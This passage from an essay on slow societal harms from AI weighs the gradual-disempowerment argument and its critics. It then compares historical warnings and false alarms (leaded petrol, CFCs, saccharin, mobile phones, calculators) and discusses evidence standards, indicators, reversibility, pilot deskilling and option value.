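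The argument does not require any AI system to disobey its owner. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) supports this point by arguing that systems which each do what their users want can still produce harmful results together, through competition and feedback. This reasoning makes the scenario possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. As Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, she distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to recover. These harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Eventually, a chain of events that a healthier society would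 have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit's scenario, by contrast, institutions may keep running very efficiently but stop serving people.

### The critics' replies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages that proceed at different speeds: inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. In fields where mistakes are serious, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

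This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to replace most workers within a few years. Individuals have adopted chatbots very quickly, and Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 900 million, but reorganising a hospital or a court around AI takes much longer. The reply is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. Slow adoption gives societies time to adapt, but they may not use it. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still differ from those of earlier technologies.

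Jedlička's criticism is more damaging because it concerns the reinforcement itself. He argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, but historically people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. In the formula above, such opposition would reduce a and b, perhaps enough to stop the runaway.

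People have already pushed back in modest ways. Speakers dropped "delve", arXiv limited submissions, and New York and Los Angeles restricted AI in schools. But opposition can also arrive late or achieve little. Australia's age limit came two decades after Facebook's launch and has hardly changed how many children use social media. Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer, perhaps wrongly, that companies would use their growing power to overcome the resistance.

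Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists, and he does not claim that opposition would make the transition smooth. His paper therefore gives more reason to doubt one particular path to disaster than to expect a good outcome.

### Observations that would count

A long fall in labour's share of the economy would support Kulveit's second premise, especially if it was steepest in the industries that use AI most. Showing that people had lost political influence would require further evidence that governments pay less attention to voters as revenue from taxing wages shrinks. Researchers could, for instance, compare countries that tax wages heavily with countries that come to rely on taxing AI companies. Rapid economic growth would not count against the theory, because the disempowerment it describes is relative.

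Jedlička's side would have a stronger case if laws that cost AI companies a great deal of money survived their lobbying and changed what they do. Organisations taking decisions back from AI after bad results, without losing out to competitors, would also support it. Slow adoption alone would favour Narayanan and Kapoor on timing but would not settle the direction of change. Kasirzadeh's theory implies that societies will take longer and longer to recover from comparable shocks, such as cyberattacks or bank failures.

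The best evidence of lasting harm to culture would be a large study finding that people who had used AI for years wrote more alike than other people, even when writing without it. Researchers could also check whether published novels, songs or research papers are becoming more similar than the trend before ChatGPT would predict. That baseline is getting harder to extend because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote the text in many works published since 2022.

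## Which warning signs told real harms from false alarms

Lower scores after people lose access to a chatbot, stories that are more alike and an overloaded preprint server could all be early signs of lasting harm from AI, or they could be false alarms. One way to judge them is to ask what correct past warnings had in common. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume begins with radiation, which was injuring people by 1896, and asbestos, which the agency says drew its first credible warning in 1898.

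Most of the cases in both volumes are missed harms, as the European Environment Agency acknowledges. Because nearly all the warnings in these cases were correct, the cases are a poor guide to which warnings to believe. For instance, the makers of leaded petrol dismissed the warnings about it, but companies dismiss mistaken warnings too. To judge whether a sign is useful, we also need to know how often it accompanies a false alarm.

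### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, but accepted only four as real false alarms: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

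Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no government had acted on the warning. In seven, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, and in six, a measure against one risk could create another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A warning counted as a false alarm only if it had led to regulation and scientists had "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The first condition excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and British vaccination rates fell because of the scare, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner filed the case under "unregulated alarms". The same category includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that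 injured many women. Their definition makes sense for studying excessive regulation, but not whether warnings are reliable.

The second condition is hard to meet because scientists can rarely show that a risk is absent. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. By that standard, many mistaken warnings will remain unresolved for decades.

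Cox (2007) made the opposite complaint in *Regulatory False Positives*, responding to an earlier version of the study. He argued that its criteria labelled uncertain risks as real, for example because nobody knew a safe threshold or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. The list of real risks does include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators class as generally safe.

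Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, which could change the result substantially. They count 28 real risks and four false alarms, but if half of the undecided cases turned out to be false alarms, the ratio would be 28 to 20. Even a perfect classification would not show how often warnings are wrong, because the 88 cases came largely from people arguing that society overreacts.

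Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a fairer sample used by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them with a generation's hindsight. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs fits this pattern. But the study that started the vaccine scare also came from doctors at a teaching hospital and appeared in *The Lancet*, so a respectable source is only modest evidence that a warning is true.

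### Swine flu and saccharin

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Experts also believed that major epidemics occurred roughly every eleven years, that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and that a new strain always caused an epidemic. These theories seemed to agree that an epidemic was due, although the last one had been in 1968, so an eleven-year cycle would have put the next in 1979. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

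One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The campaign went ahead and reached about 40 million people, but the feared epidemic never came. The government suspended the campaign in December after 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

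Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. The mistake was at least easy to recognise, because one winter was enough to test the forecast, whereas a forecast about a slow harm can't be tested that quickly.

Saccharin is closer to the slow harms in this history. The United States required warning labels on it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the rats' cancer came from a process that appears not to occur in humans. Nobody could have known that in 1977, so the labels were a reasonable response to the evidence, and they did little damage because people could still buy saccharin.

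### Calculators in the classroom

The closest precedent for the worry that AI will weaken thinking skills is the arrival of cheap calculators in schools in the 1970s, when many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (about age 9 or 10), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 later studies and found that pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests improved. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm.

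These results are good evidence against the fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic, though most of the studies were too short to detect a slow loss. They also tested calculators in schools that went on teaching arithmetic, so the warning may have been partly right about what would have happened if schools had stopped. A chatbot can do far more of a pupil's work than a calculator can, so the calculator precedent is reassuring mainly about tools that schools introduce after or alongside practice in the skill.

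### The Agency's warning about mobile phones

In September 2007 the European Environment Agency warned that mobile phones might cause brain tumours. In 2009 it called the evidence "very limited, and much contested" but stronger than before, and recommended hands-free sets, warning labels and more research. It updated the warning in 2011, the year IARC classed the radiation from phones as possibly carcinogenic. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, by Hardell, Carlberg and Gee, argued for precaution in the 2013 *Late lessons* volume. They were hardly neutral, since Hardell had led many of the studies behind the warning, and Gee worked at the Agency and had started the project.

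The evidence that mobile phones cause brain tumours looked much like the early evidence for a real slow harm. In Hardell's Swedish studies, people who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years had 2.5 times the usual odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The figure was 2.9 for tumours on the side of the head where they held the phone, and the odds were highest for people who had started before the age of 20. Interphone, a study in 13 countries, found no overall increase in glioma, but 40% higher odds among the heaviest users.

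Both teams had asked people with and without tumours to remember how they had used their phones years earlier. Someone with a tumour on the left may be more likely to remember holding the phone there. In *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization (WHO), Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues note that some studies found more tumours than expected on the side where people said they held the phone, and fewer on the other side. Phones are unlikely to protect the other side of the brain, so faulty memory is a better explanation.

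Their review of 63 articles put the glioma risk of mobile phone users at 1.01 times that of other people (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13), with no increase after more years or hours of use. National cancer records provide a separate check because they don't depend on people remembering their phone use. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* found that most American brain tumour rates held steady between 2000 and 2021, while phone subscriptions grew to outnumber people. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, report that New Zealand's records can reasonably exclude a 15% increase in risk for all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. The records would not reveal a doubling of risk among 1% of users, because that would raise the national rate by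 only 1%.

The evidence from animals is less clear. Another WHO review found with high certainty that the radiation increased two kinds of tumour in male rats, but Elwood and Karipidis, who both worked on the human review, note that other scientists have heavily criticised the animal review. In January 2026, Korean and Japanese teams reported that they had failed to reproduce the American experiment on which it partly relied. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), a commentary by Australia's radiation agency, where Karipidis works, treats this as strong evidence but concedes that 70 rats per group may be too few to detect rare cancers. If 2% of unexposed rats develop glioma, about 15% of exposed rats would have to develop it for each study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A critique quoted by Microwave News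 (2026) also criticises the studies' weak statistical power.

Judging by the human evidence, the warning that mobile phones cause brain tumours was probably a false alarm, though they could still cause tumours after a very long delay or in a small group of people. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones as undecided in 2013. They would not count the case as a false alarm in any country that had only issued advice, even if they became certain that phones are safe.

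### Panics over new media

People have also worried about each new medium. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Later generations worried about comics, television and video games. Amy Orben, one of Haidt's critics, described the pattern in 2020 as a "Sisyphean cycle". A new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it.

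Orben's history shows that public alarm is a poor warning sign, because it accompanies almost every new medium, but it does not show that the earlier fears were groundless. If researchers dropped the question of television's harms before answering it, those harms remain undecided, and television is no reason for reassurance about social media or AI. To avoid repeating the cycle, researchers could keep measuring the same outcomes with the same methods when technologies change.

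### Comparing the signs

The table compares five warnings by what people knew when each was made. It leaves out swine flu because a virus spreads by itself and does its damage quickly.

| Sign | Leaded petrol, 1925 (real) | CFCs, 1974 (real) | Saccharin, 1977 (false) | Mobile phones, 2007–2011 (probably false) | Calculators, 1970s (mostly false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes, at high doses | Yes | No | No | Plausible: less practice |
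| Agent persists or accumulates | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Rising exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm in the most exposed group | Yes | No | Only in rats | Apparently | No clear sign |
| More harm at higher doses | Unknown at street levels | Calculated, not observed | In rats | Apparently | Not established |
| Little independent research | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Exposure was rising in every case, so this sign cannot separate real harms from false alarms, although it does affect how much damage a real harm will do. Harm in the most exposed group was a good sign for lead, which had already killed plant workers. But relying on it would have meant wrongly judging CFCs safe and phones harmful. A dose-response pattern, meaning more harm at higher doses, was even less reliable. It was present in the evidence for two false alarms, phones and saccharin (in rats), but nobody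 had yet observed it for the damage that mattered most from lead and CFCs.

The most useful signs in this small group are a mechanism that scientists can check step by step and an agent that persists. Both have an obvious physical meaning for lead and CFCs. For a technology that changes habits, the nearest equivalent of persistence is an effect that continues after people stop using the tool, such as a gap in pupils' scores that remains after the summer holiday.

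A lack of independent research makes an absence of reported harm less reassuring, though it does not make harm itself more likely. While the industry controlled research on leaded petrol, the lack of published harm was very weak evidence that the fuel was safe.

Another possible sign is how the evidence changes as studies improve. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the final chapter of the 2013 volume, describes "harm expansion", in which researchers find more kinds of damage at lower doses. They linked asbestos first to lung scarring, then to lung cancer in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960. The apparent risk from phones shrank instead. But official forecasts of ozone loss also shrank just before British scientists reported the ozone hole.

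### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine questions for deciding whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. He asked how strong the association is, whether different studies agree, and whether the exposure leads to one particular disease. He also asked whether the exposure came first, whether more of it brings more disease, whether a causal link is biologically plausible, and whether it fits with other knowledge. The last two questions were whether experiments, such as removing the suspected cause, support the link, and whether it resembles a known case of cause and effect. He called these viewpoints rather than rules, and did not think any could give indisputable proof.

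Of the warning signs, experimental evidence applies best to social effects. Facebook reached American colleges in stages, for example, which let researchers compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. The order of events matters just as much, but researchers can rarely establish it without measuring the same people before and after they start using the technology.

Agreement between studies helps only if the studies have different weaknesses. If twenty surveys each question people only once, researchers can make the same mistake about cause and effect in all of them. The strength of an association is less useful when effects are small than it was for smoking, which multiplied the risk of lung cancer about tenfold. A hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers would have to be very large to explain that increase, but a small difference between families could explain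 an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

If a technology is harmful, people who use it more should usually be harmed more. This pattern can be absent when the harm comes through other people, as Haidt thinks it does with social media. Specificity, the test of whether a cause has one particular effect, needs adapting because few social technologies have only one effect. Researchers can instead check whether the damage appears only where the technology does the user's work, as they did when they compared maths problems that students could paste into a chatbot with problems they could not.

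Plausibility, coherence and analogy are the weakest guides. Almost anyone can describe a plausible way a new habit might do harm, and can compare it either with a real harm, such as leaded petrol, or with a false alarm, such as the panic over radio. In *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* (2017), Michael Carlberg and Lennart Hardell judged that the evidence on phones seemed to satisfy all nine of Bradford Hill's viewpoints, and concluded that the radiation causes glioma. In 2024, Karipidis and his team found no association between mobile phone use and glioma. The viewpoints are a useful list of questions, but they cannot correct for bias in the underlying studies.

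### Signals of an approaching tipping point

Some systems absorb pressure for years and then change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns green with algae. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described statistical signals that may come before such a change. The signals are based on the idea that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances when it is close to its tipping point. In the same way, a ball pushed away from the bottom of a bowl takes much longer to roll back if the bowl is nearly flat than if it is steep.

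A simple model shows what this does to data. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and let a be the share of that distance left after one time step:

x(next) = a · x(now) + random disturbance

If a is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step. If a is 0.9, it takes between six and seven steps to lose half. Each value then resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. Disturbances also pile up before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so the variance grows. If s² is the variance of the random disturbances, the variance of x is

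s² / (1 − a²)

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the variance about four times as large, even though the disturbances themselves have not changed.

The signals can work. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake, and in 2011 reported that they had detected the signals more than a year before its food web finished changing. They measured the lake frequently and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby.

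Social data are rarely that good. If a researcher has 20 yearly figures for trust in government and the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a resilient society from one close to collapse. Surveys also change their questions, and an election or a pandemic can increase variance without bringing a tipping point closer. Many slow harms have no tipping point. Lead, for example, damaged children steadily, so a search for slowing recovery would not have detected the harm.

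Kasirzadeh predicts that societies will recover more slowly from shocks. Measuring recovery times after many similar events would test this better than looking for patterns in a single yearly index.

### How large a study must be

A study that finds no harm is reassuring only if it was large enough to find it. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

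Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect a quarter as large, 0.05, requires about 6,300 per group, or 16 times as many.

A study with 100 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Many experiments on AI and learning are about this size, so they would usually miss an effect as small as those in the largest social media trials. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, because only unusually large results reach statistical significance.

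Assigning whole schools to different rules requires even more pupils, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools and each school tests 100 pupils, the study needs 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, times as many pupils. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would then take about 43 schools in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would take nearly 700. Testing pupils before the study starts would reduce these numbers considerably, but detecting the smallest effects would probably still require a national programme.

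### How much one sign should change our minds

Even a fairly reliable warning sign can appear in more harmless technologies than harmful ones. Suppose 10 in every 100 technologies do slow harm, and a sign appears in 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. It will appear in 8 harmful technologies and 18 harmless ones, so a technology with the sign has an 8 in 26 (about 31%) chance of being harmful. Without the sign, the chance is 2 in 74 (about 3%).

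The sign triples the probability of harm but leaves it below one half. The result also depends heavily on the share of technologies that do slow harm, which nobody knows. If that share is only 2%, the same sign raises the probability to about 7.5%.

A second sign of the same quality would raise the 31% to 64%, but only if the two signs are independent. In the mobile phone studies, the same error in people's memories could have produced both the apparent harm among the heaviest users and the apparent harm on the side of the head where they held the phone. Cancer records were a better test because they did not depend on memory. For AI, a laboratory experiment and a fall in national test scores would be much stronger evidence together than two surveys of the same kind.

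### Indicators for AI

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing early-warning signs for AI. Experts list milestones on the way to some large change, then draw arrows to show which milestones make others possible. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the "canaries" to watch. The method helps anticipate what AI systems will be able to do, but it depends on experts' opinions, and a new capability is not in itself a harm.

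To detect slow harm, researchers also need to measure people and institutions. The following indicators could be tracked now, mostly with existing data:

- Pupils' scores in supervised tests without AI. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress and the OECD's PISA tests both reuse old questions. Scores in many countries were falling before ChatGPT, so the warning sign would be a steeper fall than the earlier trend predicts, especially where pupils use AI most.
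- How often doctors find growths in colonoscopies done without AI. Britain's National Endoscopy Database collects results from hospitals, and could show a loss of skill if it recorded when AI was on.
- The share of requests in which people ask a chatbot to complete a task rather than explain it. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with Claude. This measures exposure, not harm, and outsiders depend on the company's figures.
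- How alike people's unaided writing is. Exam boards hold essays that pupils wrote under supervision before and after 2022.
- The time moderators take to check a scientific paper. ArXiv already publishes monthly submissions, but it would need to add waiting times and rejection rates to show whether checking is getting worse.
- Labour's share of income, and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the first by industry, and the OECD's *Revenue Statistics* can be used to estimate the second. Kulveit's argument about disempowerment predicts a fall in both.

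Watching several indicators will produce some false alarms by chance. If each of the six has a 5% chance of crossing its warning line by luck in any year, and they vary independently, at least one will cross in about 26% of years, and a false alarm is almost certain within ten years. Requiring the same indicator to cross its line two years running would cut the ten-year risk to about 12%, but would delay warnings by a year. Researchers should choose the lines and the rule before they see the data, because afterwards they can easily find a worrying trend in whichever series happened to fall.

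## What could be reversed, how fast and at what cost

How strong a warning must be before people act on it depends partly on the consequences of wrongly ignoring it. A school can more readily risk a mistake it could fix within a term than one that would last a century. But a harm can be easy to undo in one respect and impossible in another, so it helps to split reversibility into four questions. Can anyone stop the source? Does what has already accumulated clear from bodies, soil, air, habits or institutions? Do the people already exposed recover? Can a society rebuild the skills or institutions it has lost?

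Governments have phased out leaded petrol. Once exposure stops, blood loses half its lead in about a month, but bones hold lead for decades and soil holds it for centuries. Children who lost IQ points do not seem to regain them, even with treatment. In a trial published in 2001, Walter Rogan and colleagues gave 780 toddlers with high blood lead either a drug that helps the body excrete lead or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead modestly for some months, but three years later the treated children did no better on tests of thinking and behaviour than those given the placebo. A stronger treatment might still help.

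| Case | Can the source be stopped? | Does the legacy stock clear? | Do exposed people recover? | Can lost skills or institutions be rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes: 22 years in the US (1973–1995), 2021 worldwide | Blood: months. Bone: decades. Soil: centuries | Lost IQ: apparently not | Little was lost, apart from knowledge of alcohol fuels |
| CFCs | Mostly: 9 years from treaty to the end of production in rich countries | Ozone back to its 1980 level by about 2040 to 2066 | Skin cancers and eye damage: often not | Not applicable |
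| Printing press | Never fully, despite censorship | No: books last for centuries | Not the people executed as witches | Witch trials ended in the 18th century; religious divisions remain |
| Social media | Partly: Australia's age limit has hardly reduced use so far | Unknown | Adults: slightly better after 4 to 6 weeks. People who grew up with it: unknown | Unknown |
| AI and thinking skills | In supervised lessons, yes. At home, doubtful | Habits: unknown | Trained adults: perhaps hours to months, judging by pilots. People who never learned: unknown | Probably, while skilled teachers remain; time unknown |
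| AI, culture and institutions | Doubtful | AI-written text: no. Habits: unknown | "Delve" faded within about two years; effects on ideas unknown | Unknown |

The last three rows have so many unknowns because no large population has yet given up social media or AI for long.

### What made it possible to stop lead and CFCs

CFCs and the lead additive in gasoline both came from a small number of factories. Four companies made all the lead additive sold in the United States in the 1970s, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. Regulators could therefore regulate a few firms rather than millions of drivers and refrigerator owners.

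Both also had substitutes. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol by processing it further. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would cost them about $600 million in 1986. It expected drivers to save more than that on maintenance and fuel, because leaded petrol corrodes exhausts and spark plugs.

The third advantage was that inspectors could measure the substance causing the harm. A laboratory can find lead in a sample of petrol, and monitoring stations detected illegal CFC production by measuring the air.

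AI meets the first condition only in part. A few companies train the strongest models, on chips that very few factories can make, but developers have released many capable models for anyone to download. A downloaded model keeps working and costs almost nothing to copy, unlike CFCs, which customers eventually run out of once a factory stops making them.

People can always do the work themselves instead of using AI, but this is slower, and someone who does so may lose out to a rival who uses AI. A chatbot that explains without doing the task would be a closer equivalent of unleaded petrol. The classroom trials gave mixed evidence on whether such designs protect learning.

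Measurement is the weakest point, because no test can reliably show how much of an essay a pupil thought through. AI is also hard to define in a rule. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson lists it among technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so a rule may cover harmless uses and miss harmful ones. He finds that societies have controlled even poorly understood risks when a few competent organisations ran the facilities, as in nuclear power. Control of large data centres is similarly concentrated, but control of teenagers' phones is not. Governments could therefore stop a company from training a new model much more easily than they could stop people from relying on the models they have.

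### Substitutes with harms of their own

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the most common HFC warms the planet about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The switch still helped the climate, because a tonne of CFC-12 is equivalent to more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over roughly three decades.

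American refiners began adding MTBE, a liquid made from natural gas and petroleum products, to petrol in 1979 to replace some of the lead. They used much more of it in the 1990s, when the law required cleaner-burning fuel in smoggy cities. MTBE leaked from underground tanks, dissolved easily in groundwater and broke down slowly. Even tiny amounts make water taste of turpentine, and in 1996 Santa Monica, California, shut wells that supplied about half its water. By 2006 refiners had largely replaced MTBE with ethanol, the kind of alcohol fuel Midgley had praised in 1921.

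In both cases the substitute solved the original problem but caused a new one, in the climate or the groundwater. A school could make the same mistake with AI. If it moves all assessment into the exam hall, pupils can no longer copy from a chatbot, but they may also stop writing long essays.

### How pilots lose and regain skills

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on which skills people lose and whether they can regain them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still steer and read their instruments well, although few had practised without automated guidance. They did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival and approach without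 a significant error. When the researchers secretly made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft come close to a stall.

The team had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it could not measure how much skill each had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following along while a machine works may preserve some skill.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that long-haul crews, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is mildly encouraging because pilots can get more practice, but the study did not test whether practice restored the skill.

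Most evidence on relearning comes from people who had stopped flying altogether. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1971 study in which commercial pilots got worse for about five and a half years after qualifying. They needed only 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air. An older review that Gawron quotes found that people typically regained their former level in less than half the number of practice trials they had first needed.

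These results support the view in *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, that deskilling is in principle straightforward to repair by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. They don't support the same conclusion about never-skilling. Gawron's sources agree that the best predictor of what people retain is how well they first learned it, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines train new pilots less thoroughly. Someone who never learned a skill needs the whole original training, from a teacher who still has the skill.

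Even people who relearn a skill quickly make mistakes in the meantime. During the Covid pandemic, airlines left about 100,000 pilots working very few hours or on long leave. Fortune (2021) found dozens of mistakes that pilots had reported to a confidential American safety database and blamed on lack of practice. The reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how much more often out-of-practice pilots made mistakes.

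People also lose some kinds of job knowledge and skill more readily than others. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed especially likely to fade. But half of all the pilots struggled to program a holding pattern, regardless of how long they had been away. Lubold and colleagues suggest that a focused review may be enough to restore factual knowledge, while skills need practice in realistic situations. With only eight pilots in each group, these findings need further study.

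People often don't notice that they have lost skills, so they may not seek retraining. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew every basic manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline licence. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found a similar problem at an IT company that dropped its software for tracking fixed assets, such as equipment. The accounting staff's loss of skills became clear only after the software was gone, and it disrupted their daily work. *AI Debris* (2026) uses this research to argue that removing an AI system does not bring back the abilities it displaced. That is a fair warning to a company whose experts have left, but the pilots' results suggest that experts who stay can often recover their skills.

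### Whether people would want to go back

People who could relearn a skill may still have little reason to. Lambiotte (2026) models this mathematically in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each simulated person either works without AI and earns an amount equal to their skill, from 0 to 1, or uses AI and earns a fixed amount, b. Skill grows when people work without AI and fades when they use it, and people tend to copy those who earn more.

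A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1. But once everyone relies on AI, b must fall below about 0.32 before unaided work spreads again, because anyone who gives up AI earns little until their skill returns. Between 0.32 and 1, either way of working can persist.

The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn, but not on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it to 0.49, so a society that makes retraining quick could go back while AI was still fairly useful. In this model, former experts relearn no faster than beginners learn. If they need less than half the practice that beginners do, as Gawron's sources suggest, going back should be easier than the model implies.

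Lambiotte also tests a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6 in a version of the model where a few people switch at random. If people reconsider their choice once a week, about 16 weeks at the higher value is enough to leave most of them relying on AI afterwards. That figure is based on skills adapting in about five weeks, which is far too fast for most professions. The people in the model also never plan ahead, and nobody makes them practise, as a licensing body could.

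Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a gloomier conclusion, that people who have lost nearly all of a skill could hardly recover it even if AI disappeared. Their equation does not support this. If H is skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the speed of learning, then without AI

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

Learning is very slow when skill (H) is close to zero, but speeds up as skill returns. If getting from 10% to 50% of full skill takes two years, getting there from zero takes a little over four. That delay is serious, but a society could recover from it. Park and colleagues also cite Bastani's school experiment as evidence about recovery, although it tested pupils only once after they had practised. Their model is better evidence that people could slide into dependence than that they could never get out.

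### The value of keeping a choice open

When a harm may be irreversible, waiting can be valuable even if going ahead looks worthwhile on average. Economists call this benefit option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), developed the idea independently.

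Suppose that wide use of a technology pays 10 in each of two periods, and that there is a 0.3 chance that it is harmful. If it is, using it widely in either period causes permanent damage costing 60. Leaving aside any discount for later costs and benefits, adopting it widely at once is worth

10 + 10 − 0.3 × 60 = 2

A limited trial pays only 4 in the first period but does no lasting damage. If it reveals the truth, society can expand a harmless technology and drop a harmful one, so the trial is worth

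4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is the gain from choosing after the facts are known instead of committing to whichever choice looks best on average. Here, expanding in the second period without new information would be worth 10 − 18, or −8, so society would stop and get 0. With full information, society would expand only if the technology is harmless, which is worth 7 on average, so the option value is 7. Option value does not depend on risk aversion, but it falls to zero if waiting brings no new information.

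Slow harms cause trouble at exactly this point. Let d be the probability that the trial detects a real harm. After a clean result, the chance that the technology is harmful is

0.3(1 − d) / [0.7 + 0.3(1 − d)]

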